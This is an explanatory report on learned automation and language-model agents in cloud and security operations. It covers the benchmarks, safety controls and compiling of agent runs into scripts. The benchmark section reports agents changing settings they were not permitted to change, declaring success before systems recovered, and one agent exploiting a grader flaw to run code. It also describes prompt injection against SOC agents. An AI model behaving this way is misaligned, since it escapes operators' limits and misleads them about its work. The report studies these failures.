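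In production, Deoxys reduced average downtime by 53% compared with the previous written rule. That rule was a weak baseline because it waited for a period that depended on the hardware and a few signals, rebooted the server, and waited again before moving anything. In a simulator, the reduction was a little over 14% compared with the best existing method. As with learned autoscalers, the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline.

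Narya's successor, Azure Failure Prediction & Detection, became operational in 2024. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues report in *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* that it cut reboots by a further 36% or more. The new system adds *contextual* bandits, which take each server's features into account. It also covers more kinds of failure and speeds up repairs, so the 36% doesn't measure the effect of the contextual bandits alone. The repair steps are much the same as those in Azure's old written plan: block new work, move the virtual machines if possible, and send the server to a technician.

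A short list of actions also limits how much a better model can achieve. *Orchestrating Cross-Layer Anomaly Detection and Mitigation to Address Gray Failures* concerns servers that still respond but serve customers badly. According to the paper, existing automatic repairs are mostly reboots and similar operations on the whole server, so people must handle most production problems. The paper's system, which runs on millions of servers, adds finer-grained actions at other levels.

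### Legitimate email in quarantine

From 25 April 2025, a model that screens for risky messages in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, marked legitimate email from Gmail as spam. The service then automatically moved it out of people's inboxes. Microsoft attributed the errors to the messages' similarity to ones used in spam attacks, in a notice (EX1064599) quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*. The company restored the model's previous version and reported on 1 May that this had solved the problem. Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's status feed, lists the incident as restored on 2 May.

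The model could be both wrong and confident. In *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, a post on Microsoft's forum, janakkhadka (2025) described an email that the service delivered to one recipient but quarantined for another as "High Confidence Phish". A higher threshold does little to prevent such mistakes, because the formula assumes that the model's probability is accurate.

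Similar errors happened around the same time. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that an Exchange Online model flagged legitimate Adobe emails from 22 to 24 April. AppRiver's *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024) records that a change in December 2024 to the model that filters outgoing mail caused it to flag customers' own messages. Such mistakes tend to cluster because one model serves many customers and classifies similar emails similarly. A filter that is right 99% of the time on average can still block a large share of one company's mail for a week.

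Written rules can do the same damage. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), another service notice, describes legitimate messages that Exchange Online quarantined as phishing between 5 and 12 February 2026. An updated rule about web addresses caused the incident, which lasted longer than the Gmail one. Engineers can read a rule to see which addresses it matches, but have to test a model on examples to find its mistakes. Recipients were affected the same way in both incidents, because the actuator was the same and the change reached them before anyone caught the error. Staged releases and a quick way to undo a change would help in both cases.

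### Learned judgement, little discretion

The spam filter and attack disruption both use a trained model's judgement to trigger or select actions that people defined. Whether a decision counts as learned should depend on the judgement, because that part came from data and is where the model's errors begin. Nobody could have predicted the Gmail incident from knowing only that a spam filter can deliver or quarantine a message.

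The model largely determines which accounts the software disables, although raising the threshold from 90% to 99% changes how many. Some people would count these systems as ordinary automation because the software acts only when the model's score passes a written threshold. Others care less about errors than about what an AI system could do if it pursued its own aims. They give more weight to how much discretion a system has, and a spam filter has very little.

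A count can address both concerns by classifying the decision as learned and listing the actions the model is allowed to take. It should also record how many people each decision can affect, because a model limited to a yes-or-no choice still has wide reach if it makes that choice about every email an organisation receives.

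## Language-model agents that investigate and act

Unlike Narya, which could choose only among repairs that engineers had listed for it, a language-model agent can write its own commands and decides what to investigate before acting. It works in a loop. Software sends the model the alert, instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a log search. The software runs the search, adds the result to the earlier text and sends everything back. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test of automated operations, the loop for one of the simpler agents ends when the model stops calling tools, after ten steps, or after 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

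### One incident from alert to repair

Suppose an online shop's monitoring reports at 14:40 that 12% of checkouts are failing. An agent might handle the alert like this:

1. It reads the alert, the other alerts from the past hour and the list of recent changes.
2. It forms a hypothesis. The checkout service got a new release at 14:20, so the release may be faulty.
3. It searches the logs for the first failure, which came at 14:05, before the release.
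4. It revises the hypothesis. The error messages show that the database is refusing connections, and a count shows that the reporting service holds most of them. Someone raised that service's connection limit at 14:03.
5. It proposes to restore the old limit and restart the reporting service.
6. It asks the on-call engineer, because its permissions cover the checkout service but not the reporting service. The engineer approves, and the agent makes the change.
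7. It verifies the repair. Failures fall to 0.1%, but 300 orders are still waiting for payment, so the agent keeps the ticket open until the queue is empty.

A script attached to the same alert might well have rolled back the release, as the rule-based runbook in SRE-Marathon does whenever a service's error rate is too high. That would have removed a harmless release and left customers unable to pay.

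The agent decided for itself which explanation to test first, which logs to search, how much evidence was enough and when the job was finished. In the repair script for the ten web servers, people had decided all of this in advance, including the three health checks that end it. People usually still decide whether an agent acts or asks, by setting its permissions.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an incident on the team that runs Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because responses from one of Kiro's models were stalling partway through. A drop in availability can come from a capacity problem, fraud, a bad release or a badly tuned alarm, and the evidence for each is in different logs with different query languages. Within 14 minutes, an AI agent had posted a diagnosis that narrowed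 the cause to a software bug or a problem with adding capacity, and recommended next steps. An engineer read it and typed a one-sentence decision.

Read operations make up 96.9% of this agent's tool calls, and the team can require approval for the rest. A mistaken search wastes a few seconds, so it makes sense to give an agent freedom to read first. But one success isn't enough to tell how often the agent's diagnoses are right.

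### Repairing a cloud network

Agents that make repairs themselves need more controls. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls. The system runs at "a major cloud provider", presumably Azure, since Malik works in Microsoft's Azure networking division.

The system divides the loop among four agents. When a switch in a data centre starts losing data, for example, the *intake agent* classifies the incident, judges its urgency, looks up the switch's connections and history, and decides whether the system should handle it. The *planning agent* identifies the most likely cause and writes a plan, such as moving traffic to a second switch and restarting the first. The plan must include criteria for success and conditions for giving up. The *execution agent* locks the switch against other changes, records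 its current state and carries out the steps one at a time, checking the results as it goes. The *verification agent* tests the switch, compares its state with what the plan expected and monitors it for a set period in case the fault returns. If the repair fails, this agent triggers a rollback. If any agent doesn't respond in time, the software calls a person.

The agents act through *skills*, which are tools with a fixed, typed interface. For example, a restart skill might accept only the name of one device, so an agent couldn't use it to restart a whole building's switches at once. Each skill comes with a list of the permissions it needs and a note on whether running it twice is safe. Skills run in a sandbox with limits on time, memory and network access, and the system logs every use. The planning agent can combine skills in an order that nobody specified in advance, and when an incident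 is unfamiliar, it can search for skills whose descriptions seem to fit. It has more discretion than Narya but much less than an agent with a command line.

Before the agents act, the system runs fixed safety checks that always give the same answer for the same plan. It works out which customers would suffer if the action failed, whether there is enough spare equipment to do without the device, and whether other work in progress would add to the damage. Plans that exceed a set limit go to a person. Other rules cap how often the agents can act and how many devices they can affect at once. The check for spare equipment serves the same purpose as the count of healthy servers in the repair script. Although the agents' plans are unpredictable, people can read these rules and tell which plans they would stop.

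Operators can increase the agents' authority in steps:

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0 (advisory) | Suggest an action for a person to carry out |
| 1 (supervised) | Act after a person approves |
| 2 (monitored) | Act alone, with a person reviewing the action afterwards |
| 3 (autonomous) | Act without people in approved categories of incident |
| 4 (self-improving) | Also refine its own procedures based on results |

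To move up a level, the agents must do well for a sustained period on several measures, including their success rate and how often people overrule them. If they fail too often in one category of incident, the system automatically lowers their level for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can go back to giving advice. At Level 4, the system would be adaptive in the broader sense even with frozen weights, because the procedures it follows would change with experience.

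Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help, in minutes instead of hours. It made an unnecessary repair in under 5% of cases, and none of these repairs had an effect customers could see.

The results suggest that a large operator can let agents repair network equipment unattended. They don't show how much of the operator's work the agents do, because Malik doesn't give the number of incidents or list the categories. If the supported categories made up 30% of all incidents, a 90% success rate in them would cover 27% of the total. The success rate is high partly because, under the promotion rules, the agents would lose their authority in any category where they often failed. Malik compares the agents' speed with that of engineers working by hand, and good scripts might have achieved much of the same improvement.

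Playbooks are the main source of knowledge for the planning and execution agents, so scripts are a natural comparison. The system observes how engineers resolve incidents and encodes the common patterns as playbooks with preconditions, steps, decision points and final checks. It then tests the playbooks against past incidents. A person takes over when an incident looks too different from known ones or an agent's confidence is low.

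The system therefore acts alone mostly where a written procedure already exists. There, the model probably contributes mainly by recognising the incident, picking the playbook and adapting it to the device. This is closer to choosing from a fixed list than to composing new actions.

### Agents compared with playbooks

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu have twice compared language models with playbooks for planning responses to cyberattacks, but neither comparison includes measurements. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025), they trained a small model on 68,000 incidents paired with responses. At each step, the model proposes three actions and simulates the rest of the recovery after each one. The software then recommends the action with the shortest simulated recovery.

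They tested the method on logs from 25 incidents and counted the actions each plan needed, with an action counted twice if it included unnecessary steps. The method averaged 13.5, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5, the best of three much larger models that are now well out of date. Without the simulations, the small model's average rose to 20.9. The share of failed recoveries hardly differed, at 3.0% for the small model and 3.3% for Gemini.

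*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) adds a test of whether the model agrees with itself. Let *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ be the model's predictions of how much work would remain after each of its three proposed actions, and let *M* be their average. Then:

consistency = exp(−0.9 × [(*T*₁ − *M*)² + (*T*₂ − *M*)² + (*T*₃ − *M*)²] ÷ 3)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The software recommends an action only if the score is above 0.9. Otherwise it gets feedback from an expert or from a trial on a copy of the system, and the model tries again. Predictions of 10, 11 and 12 score 0.55, and predictions of 10, 10 and 11 score 0.82, so the predictions have to be almost identical to pass the threshold.

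The researchers chose the threshold using 100 cases in which they had checked by hand that the model's preferred action was useless or harmful. They set it so that such an action would get through at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds only if new incidents resemble the 100 cases.

The new method averaged 12.0, compared with 16.2 for Gemini. However, the model had a lot of help, because whenever it was inconsistent, it received an explanation of why its preferred action would or wouldn't work.

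In both papers, the researchers argue that their method is better than playbooks because it needs no experts to configure it and produces more specific actions. An appendix to the 2026 paper adds that its plans are two or three pages long, while playbooks often exceed 40. But nobody ran a playbook on the 25 incidents, and the 40-page example is a guide from the US agency CISA for people to follow, not a playbook that SOAR software runs. The method also needed people to check the 100 cases. Hammar and colleagues call it a complement to playbooks, and their 2025 paper recommends that a person check its actions in most cases.

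Tian and colleagues compared agents with a runbook in cloud operations. Their test software runs three demonstration applications and introduces about 60 faults in an hour. Each fault lasts four to twelve minutes, and about six are active at once on average. Every two minutes, each method gets the full history of alerts and has 110 seconds to respond. For each fault, a method earns a third of a point for linking the fault to its alerts, another third for also naming the faulty service and component, and the last third for then repairing the fault in time. The final score is out of 100.

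The runbook groups alerts by the service they name and looks up the response in a table. It responds to high error rates with a rollback, to an unavailable service with more copies, and to most other problems with a restart. The runbook scored 33.5. The researchers also tested nine language-model methods with two models each, and 17 of the 18 combinations scored lower than the runbook, some as low as 3.7.

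The one that did better, Keep-agent with the model Kimi K2.5, scored 41.3 and also relies on written rules, which group the alerts before the model makes a single plan for diagnosis and repair in each round. Another method used the same model, prompt format and log retrieval but left the grouping to the model, and scored only 23.5. With the other model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the scores were 31.3 with the grouping rules and 8.2 without them. The rules therefore seem to add about 20 points, though scores can vary a good deal between runs. One agent scored 7 and 17 on the same application under two different schedules of faults.

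No method was good at repairs. The runbook fixed 2.4% of faults in time, and no agent did better. Users had 11% more failed or slow requests with the runbook than with no response at all, and between 23% fewer and 50% more with the language-model methods.

The test was hard for the agents because each run had to cost less than $8, which led the researchers to use cheaper models, and because a new fault appeared every minute, which few real teams face. One agent's score rose from 25.4 to 38.9 in shorter runs with only five faults, although those runs also differed in other ways. The results are good evidence that written rules help cheap models sort through large numbers of alerts. Less structure may be better for diagnosis. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that simple set-ups around a language model outperform agents with hand-crafted diagnostic procedures.

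### What the best agents can repair

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests stronger models on one incident at a time. An agent has an hour to repair a broken system, such as an online shop, a company's business software or a chat service modelled on Slack. The service must recover under continuing traffic, and the repair must last, leave protected data intact and change nothing that is off limits. In October 2026, the best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, succeeded in 64.3% of attempts. Averaged over all reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. The benchmark has only 20 tasks, so that gap is too small to say which model is better.

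Some older benchmarks check less. According to Fu and colleagues, AIOpsLab counts a repair as successful if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench does so if the alert clears. OpenRCA tests only whether an agent can identify the cause of a failure in recorded data. *SREGym* (2026) runs live systems and counts a repair as successful if the fault is gone and the system is healthy. Its best repair rate in May 2026 was 78.5%, with models that are now several months old. The tests differ as well as the models, so the difference between that figure and 64.3% doesn't mean that agents have got worse.

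In Incident-Arena, agents typically made their first correct change within about three minutes. They carried out every action in the reference solution in 55% of attempts, but 41% of those attempts still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the system had recovered, for example while a backlog was still clearing. In nearly all the rest, the agent failed a safety check, often because it kept changing things after the fix. Some agents raised a connection limit correctly and then raised it too far.

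More reasoning didn't help much. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, going from the lowest setting to the highest raised the success rate from 39% to 44% and more than doubled the cost. A written rule for when to stop might help more, as long as it requires checking for remaining damage as well as whether the alarm has stopped.

People can still do some of this work far better than automated systems. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a 2026 test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

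Agents also struggle with security incidents. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 leading models disk copies from ten hacked cloud servers, with the alerts and scan results for each. The models reliably found the problems that alerts pointed to, but had trouble finding intrusions that hadn't set off an alert. No model found everything and produced a complete repair plan for even one server. That standard is strict but reasonable, since an attacker needs only one remaining way in.

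Other security benchmarks focus on the investigation. An agent can reach the right verdict just by restating the alert, which *SIR-Bench* (2026) calls "alert parroting". Its 794 test cases therefore require evidence that wasn't in the alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) has the agent search a live SIEM for evidence and decide whether to escalate an alert, a junior analyst's basic decision. The older ExCyTIn-Bench has agents answer questions about security logs.

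These benchmarks test agents working alone, but many teams will use agents alongside an analyst. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), for example, proposes a structured workflow in which several language models handle some of the early steps but are not fully autonomous. An analyst may catch an agent's mistakes, or may approve a wrong diagnosis because it is well written. Testing the agent alone can't show which happens more often. A better test would have the same analysts handle similar incidents with and without an agent, in random order.

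### Failures that scripts don't have

Unlike a script, a language model may respond differently when given the same input twice, because it calculates probabilities for the next token and the software usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. In an example from Hammar and colleagues, a model responding to a suspected attack on a database might propose isolating the server, blocking the attacker's address or updating the firewall rules. Each could be reasonable, but isolating the server would also cut off every service that depends on it.

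Randomness makes agents harder to test. If an agent takes a harmful action 1% of the time in a given situation, there is about a 60% chance that it won't appear in 50 test runs. For critical decisions, Malik's system queries models several times and requires the answers to agree. That catches occasional mistakes, but not mistakes the models make every time. A team can also save a successful run as a script, which removes the randomness but also the agent's ability to adjust.

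Agents also read text that outsiders can write, such as the requested addresses in a web server's logs or the messages in a mail system. A script only compares this text with a pattern, but an agent's model receives it together with its instructions and can't always tell the two apart. An attacker may therefore be able to steer the agent by leaving text where it will look, a technique known as *prompt injection*. This is a particular concern in a SOC, where agents routinely examine attackers' material. Narrow permissions and fixed checks on plans limit the damage because they work the same way whatever led the agent to propose an action. They help less against a wrong verdict, since even an agent that can only read and report might report a real attack to an analyst as harmless.

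Finally, agents can take actions that nobody listed. In 448 of the 1,948 failures in Incident-Arena, the agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit it to change, and most of those settings were in a different part of the system from the fault. In an earlier version of one task, an agent exploited a flaw in the test environment and could then run code on the machine that graded it. Fu and colleagues also cite a study in which coding agents given incomplete instructions for operations work overstepped their limits in 56–68% of runs.

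Something similar may have happened outside benchmarks in December 2025, when AWS had an interruption that press reports linked to the Kiro agent. Amazon replied that permissions were at fault. Both accounts could be right, because this kind of harm requires both an overly broad permission and a bad choice by the agent. Permissions are easier to fix, because a team can remove one in minutes, while nobody yet knows how to make an agent's choices fully reliable.

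## Rules that models write

Some operators now routinely save an agent's successful runs as rule-based scripts. A language model works out a procedure once, and ordinary software then repeats it.

When a task recurs, having a model write code for it can soon take fewer tokens than asking a model every time. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 requests that each required picking a software function and filling in its inputs. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens, and the code then completed 96% of the tasks without using any more. Asking a model every time would have used more tokens than that after about 17 requests.

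### From an agent's run to a script

Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes how a cloud operator gradually replaces the work of its network-repair agents with scripts. Suppose a port on a network switch starts corrupting data and no existing playbook fits:

1. An agent investigates. It can read whatever it needs, but a person must approve any change. The system records every step in a *trace*.
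2. If the repair works, software turns the trace into a template. It lists the tool calls in order, works out which ones used the results of others, and identifies the conditions that led the agent down one branch or another. It replaces details such as the switch's name with blanks to fill in, and keeps each approval as a gate.
3. Repeated runs of the template show which steps still need a model. If the model always classifies a certain error message as a faulty cable, a written rule takes over that step. If its reasoning varies but the outcome doesn't, the step keeps the model but gives it a narrow, single-purpose prompt. The result is a *hybrid* playbook, in which the model interprets information but doesn't choose actions.
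4. After more runs, rules replace the remaining model calls wherever a rule can express the decision. The playbook is now an ordinary script.

A playbook has to meet set conditions before each promotion. The operator can change these defaults:

| Stage | Tokens per run | Conditions for reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-led | 10,000–50,000 | None |
| Hybrid | 1,000–5,000 | At least 10 successful runs, with the same sequence of actions in 90% of them; no safety violations; no recent human override; passes tests generated from earlier traces |
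| Fully scripted | 0 | At least 50 successful hybrid runs; the model's classifications are 99% consistent; the rules cover every variation in the input seen so far; passes all tests without the model; a person reviews the logic |

Playbooks must qualify for more autonomy individually, so installing a more capable model doesn't give any of them more. This policy is sensible because a model's general ability is weak evidence of whether a particular repair is safe to automate.

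Sixty successful runs are good evidence about common situations, but they can easily miss something that happens once in 100 incidents, as can the 50 test runs of an agent. Malik acknowledges that the system can promote a playbook too early, and relies on human review and demotion to limit the harm.

The system automatically demotes a playbook to a stage with more model involvement if it fails to run, violates a safety rule or fails one of its tests. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and a script could no longer read it. The system moved the playbook back to the hybrid stage so that a model could interpret the new format, and promoted it again after a series of clean runs.

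That failure was easy to detect because the script stopped working. The generated tests might not catch a silent failure, like the one the renamed "verdict" field caused in the phishing example, because they come from traces recorded before the change.

### The results after eight months

When the system launched, agents led essentially all of its runs. Eight months later, about 45% of runs were fully scripted, 30% were hybrid and 25% were still agent-led. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so the total cost fell by roughly 40% or more.

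The new mix of runs is enough to explain the saving. At the midpoints of the table's ranges, an agent-led run uses 30,000 tokens and a hybrid run 3,000. The average run after eight months would use 8,400 tokens, 72% less than at launch. If the scripted runs had stayed hybrid, the saving would still have been about 68%. Most of the saving therefore comes from ending open-ended investigation, and removing the model completely adds little. Consistency is the better reason to remove it, since Malik puts reproducibility at about 50% for agent-led runs, 90% for hybrid runs and 100% for scripts.

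These results come from one organisation and one kind of work, with no control group. Engineers might have written scripts by hand for the most common faults in the same eight months. The 45% is a share of runs, so a few scripts for very frequent faults could account for most of it. Malik expects less benefit where most incidents are new, since those would still need an agent.

Malik argues that each promotion improves safety, because people can check a script in advance and it does the same thing every time. But a script also repeats any mistake it contains. Agent-led runs rely on a person approving each change, whereas scripts rely mainly on logic that someone has reviewed once. A person asked to approve restarting a switch might know that technicians are working on it, but a script can take this into account only if it includes a test for it.

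### What a trace leaves out

Turning a trace into a script requires separating the necessary steps from the accidental ones. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) studies this problem using benchmarks of everyday tasks, such as booking travel and requesting payments. It keeps one step before another only if the later step uses a value that could have come only from the earlier one. In the travel data, only 58% of pairs of consecutive steps were linked this way, so a script that copied the agent's exact order would have enforced many orderings that were coincidental.

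One task was to request money from someone through a payment app. Across three recorded runs, the agent made 34 calls to the apps, many of them to read documentation or retry something that had failed. The compiled workflow needed 11. The researchers then built the workflow from each pair of runs and tested it on the remaining one. It passed every check in two of the three tests. In the other test, the recipient was in the user's phone contacts but not in the payment app's list of friends, and the agent hadn't looked in the contacts in either of the runs used to build the workflow. The workflow stopped and asked for help, which is the right response when money is involved.

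The compiler did not produce a workflow for another task, changing a music playlist, because the traces didn't show whether the agent had added or removed songs. A wrong guess could have damaged someone's library.

Traces also record only what the agent tried. El Yadouni and Li first concluded that the payment workflow needed both ways of finding a recipient, because the agent had used both. Further tests showed that searching the phone contacts would have worked in all three cases. A repair script can contain unnecessary steps too. If an agent always moves traffic off a port before restarting it, the traces can't show whether moving the traffic was necessary.

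### A scheduling formula for Borg

AlphaEvolve's heuristic for Borg came from a search through possible programs, with no agent's run to copy. Language models proposed changes to the formula that Borg was already using, and a simulator of Google's data centres scored each version on past workloads. The best versions then served as examples for further proposals. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* includes the resulting function, which is seven lines long and amounts to:

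score = −(*c* + *m* + *m* ÷ *c* + *c* ÷ *m*)

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The two ratios add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal, and to more when the job would take a larger share of one resource than of the other. Borg favours the machine with the highest score, although it also considers other objectives.

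In the earlier example, a task needs 2 cores and 8 gigabytes. On the machine with 10 cores and 8 gigabytes free, *c* is 0.2 and *m* is 1, so the score is −6.4. On the machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, *c* and *m* are both 0.5, so the score is −3. The second machine has the higher score, so it gets the task, which avoids stranding 8 cores on the first.

Google tested the formula on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, then deployed it across all its data centres. By May 2025, the formula had been in production for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

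Borg first filters out machines that can't run the job and uses the formula only to rank the rest, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine. Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have put a neural network into the scheduler, because AlphaEvolve's code performed better and was easier to understand, debug and deploy.

An engineer can see from the formula that it gives emptier machines higher scores when the balance between processor and memory is the same, so it tends to spread work out. It would also divide by zero for a job that requested no memory, so other code has to handle that case. But reading it doesn't explain why this combination of terms suits Google's workloads better than another. The evidence for that comes from the simulator and from measurements after deployment.

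### Compiling troubleshooting guides

Many companies already have written procedures that a model could convert into software. *AutoTSG* (Shetty, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) used machine learning and program synthesis, which generates code automatically, to turn Microsoft's troubleshooting guides into executable workflows. Microsoft's *LLexus* later did the same with language-model agents. According to *Intent-based System Design and Operation* (2025), *LLexus* turns a guide into an executable plan that runs when a new incident occurs.

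*StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to convert guides written by people into graphs of steps, with links showing which step comes next and under what condition. Because people supply the procedure, the model has less influence than in Malik's system, though it can still change the procedure's meaning. The model identified the steps almost perfectly, but only 91% of the links it produced were correct, and 92% of the conditions matched the intended meaning. If errors were independent, the graph of a guide with eight conditions would have about an even chance of containing at least one wrong condition. The people who wrote the guides therefore review the graphs.

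StepFly succeeded on about 94% of its tests, which used 80 real incidents and 15 guides that experienced engineers had first rewritten for clarity. Unlike a fully scripted playbook, it still needs a model to carry out each step and judge the conditions. Mao and colleagues also found that most of the 92 guides they studied weren't ready for automation, often because they didn't describe an action or gave a condition that nobody could measure. A model that compiles such a guide has to fill these gaps itself as well as translate the text.

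Models can also write the guides. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) generated them from records of past incidents at Microsoft. To prevent invented commands, it required the model to copy every command exactly from engineers' comments. Of the 26 engineers who evaluated the guides, only 42% rated their factual accuracy positively, and 19% were satisfied overall. The sample is small, but the result makes sense, because a genuine command can still be wrong for the incident or come at the wrong point in the procedure.

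### Runbook edits that people accept

In a more cautious approach, an agent suggests changes to the runbook and engineers decide which to make. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a 17-week trial of this at AWS, with eight engineers and 232 incident tickets. In the first eight weeks, an agent searched the runbook and logs and posted an initial diagnosis on each ticket. In the last nine, another agent also compared each resolved ticket with the runbook and suggested edits to fill any gaps.

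D'Antonio and Xie report that repair times fell and that engineers liked the system, but they consider their measurements inconclusive. Their weekly figures don't show a lasting improvement. The average time to resolve tickets raised by automatic alarms fell from 12.9 days in the third week to 0.7 in the eighth. After the agent began suggesting edits, the weekly average varied between 1 and 9 days with no clear trend. Across all alarm tickets, the average was 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 in the second.

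The suggestions also didn't lead to more edits. Engineers submitted 28 runbook changes in the first phase and 21 in the second, although the second had twice as many tickets. The extra tickets may have left them less time for documentation. The study had no control group and no figures from before the first phase, so it can't show whether the agent helped or harmed. Better runbooks might also take longer than nine weeks to affect repair times.

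Engineers caught at least one error in review, when the agent suggested checking a log file that didn't exist for that service and an engineer rejected the edit. D'Antonio and Xie also recommend keeping the agent from reading its own earlier feedback, because it may treat a mistaken suggestion as evidence and repeat it.

### What remains without the model

Borg would keep placing jobs by the same formula if Google switched off AlphaEvolve. If Malik's operator lost access to its language models, the 45% of runs that are fully scripted would continue, but agent-led runs would stop and hybrid runs would stall at the steps that need a model. The scripts would also lose their fallback, because demotion depends on a model taking over when a script fails.

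Because scripts run independently of the model that wrote them, withdrawing a faulty model also leaves its existing scripts unchanged. If a model tended to choose overly aggressive restart thresholds, every script with such a threshold will keep using it until someone changes it. To find those scripts, the operator needs a record of which model wrote each one and which traces it came from.

### What a reviewer can see

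The port repair might end up as this invented script:

```
if errors_per_minute > 500 and spare_links >= 2:
    move traffic to a spare link
    restart the port
    wait 10 minutes
    if errors_per_minute < 50:
        close the ticket
    else:
        page an engineer
```

A reviewer can see every action the script can take. It restarts one port, never a whole switch, and calls an engineer if the restart doesn't help. The script is only eight lines long, so a harmful command would be hard to hide in it, provided that the reviewer also checks what each command does.

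Omissions are harder to spot because the reviewer has to notice that a line is missing. For example, when fewer than two spare links remain, the script does nothing, although that is when an engineer is most needed. The script also doesn't record why the threshold is 500, whether all the traces came from one type of switch, or whether a simpler repair would have worked.

Better records make it possible to answer some of these questions. TraceCompiler stores the evidence for each required ordering, including the value that passed between the steps and the alternative sources it ruled out. Tests can reveal other problems, but they need review too. El Yadouni and Li's test program left out part of a search, which made one way of finding a recipient look less useful than it was. They found the error only after a round of review had missed it.

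Automatic checks catch some faults in generated code but miss others. Trooskens and colleagues run generated code through a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run and a comparison with known correct answers. In a separate security test, their code scanner classified 87.5% of cases correctly and raised no false alarms, so the remaining 12.5% were unsafe code that it passed.

Review also becomes harder as the number of rules grows. *SuperDRI* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that learned a troubleshooting graph with more than 10,000 nodes from over 1,300 incidents. Engineers can edit any node, but nobody could review the whole graph as closely as a short script. A large collection of short scripts would be similarly hard to review, especially if the scripts could interact. D'Antonio and Xie warn that people may start to ignore proposed changes if there are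 too many.

Review makes a script the reviewer's own only to the extent that the reviewer remakes the model's decisions. If someone just reads the port script and approves it, the model still determined the threshold and the order of the steps. A reviewer who works out a new threshold from the network's records, adds the missing step of paging an engineer and tests a simpler repair has remade many of those decisions, though both scripts would carry the same note that a person had reviewed them.

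## How much of today's automation is learned or adaptive

No public source measures what share of the automated decisions in cloud and security operations comes from trained models. Surveys record whether organisations use AI, and a few large companies report how much work one of their systems handles. These figures measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully averaged, but together they rule out some estimates of that share.

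### What a count would need

Measuring how much of today's automation is learned or adaptive requires choosing what to count. Automated actions are the obvious choice, but counting them gives equal weight to adding one copy of a web service and cutting a data-centre switch off from the network. One could instead count the computing resources that a decision controls, or the organisations that use learned automation at all.

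Even within one company, the measured share of automation depends on whether one counts jobs or changes. Among 10,000 Google jobs with manual memory limits, Rzadca and colleagues counted 334 limit changes in a month. Autopilot changed limits a few hundred times as often per job. If half of a fleet's jobs had manual limits and half used Autopilot, Autopilot would control half of the jobs but make over 99% of the changes. A count of changes also leaves out most of what Autopilot does. On roughly 70% of days, a job's limit stayed the same, although the software kept recalculating it.

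Counting learned decisions also requires a definition of "learned" that is applied to each decision separately, and logs that record what made each decision. An ordinary log might show that a service account disabled a user at 14:05. The entry would also have to include what set the condition, what set the action, which version of the rule or model was running, and whether a person or a model wrote the rule.

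Customers often can't fill in those fields. A security product may return the verdict "malicious" without showing whether it came from a trained model or a list of known bad files. SOCs also tend to measure other things. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), from the security training organization SANS, reports that the number of incidents handled has been the most common SOC metric for ten years running, and 70% of respondents use it. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (SANS Institute, 2025) found that the typical SOC still reported its metrics manually. A team that compiles incident totals by hand is unlikely to know how many of its automatic account lockouts began with a model's score.

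### An invented month

Suppose a company has perfect logs, and its software takes 1,000,000 automated actions in a month:

| What made the choice | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that people wrote | 750,000 | 75% |
| Scripts that models wrote | 200,000 | 20% |
| Classifiers that trigger fixed responses | 45,000 | 4.5% |
| Language-model agents | 5,000 | 0.5% |

The learned share of automation is 0.5% if only agents are counted, 5% if classifiers are included, and 25% if the count covers every action that a model had a part in, including by writing the script. People could describe any of these figures as the share of automation that "uses AI", although the largest is 50 times the smallest.

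The middle figure fits the definition of a learned decision, because no model is involved when the 200,000 scripts run. The 25% figure still shows how much of the company's automation reflects a model's choices.

Changing the unit from actions to labour saved can have an even larger effect. Suppose each agent run saves an engineer 30 minutes, each classifier-triggered response saves one minute, and each scripted or rule-based action saves ten seconds. The month's automation then saves about 5,900 hours. Agents account for 2,500 of those hours, or 42%, even though they perform only a small fraction of the actions.

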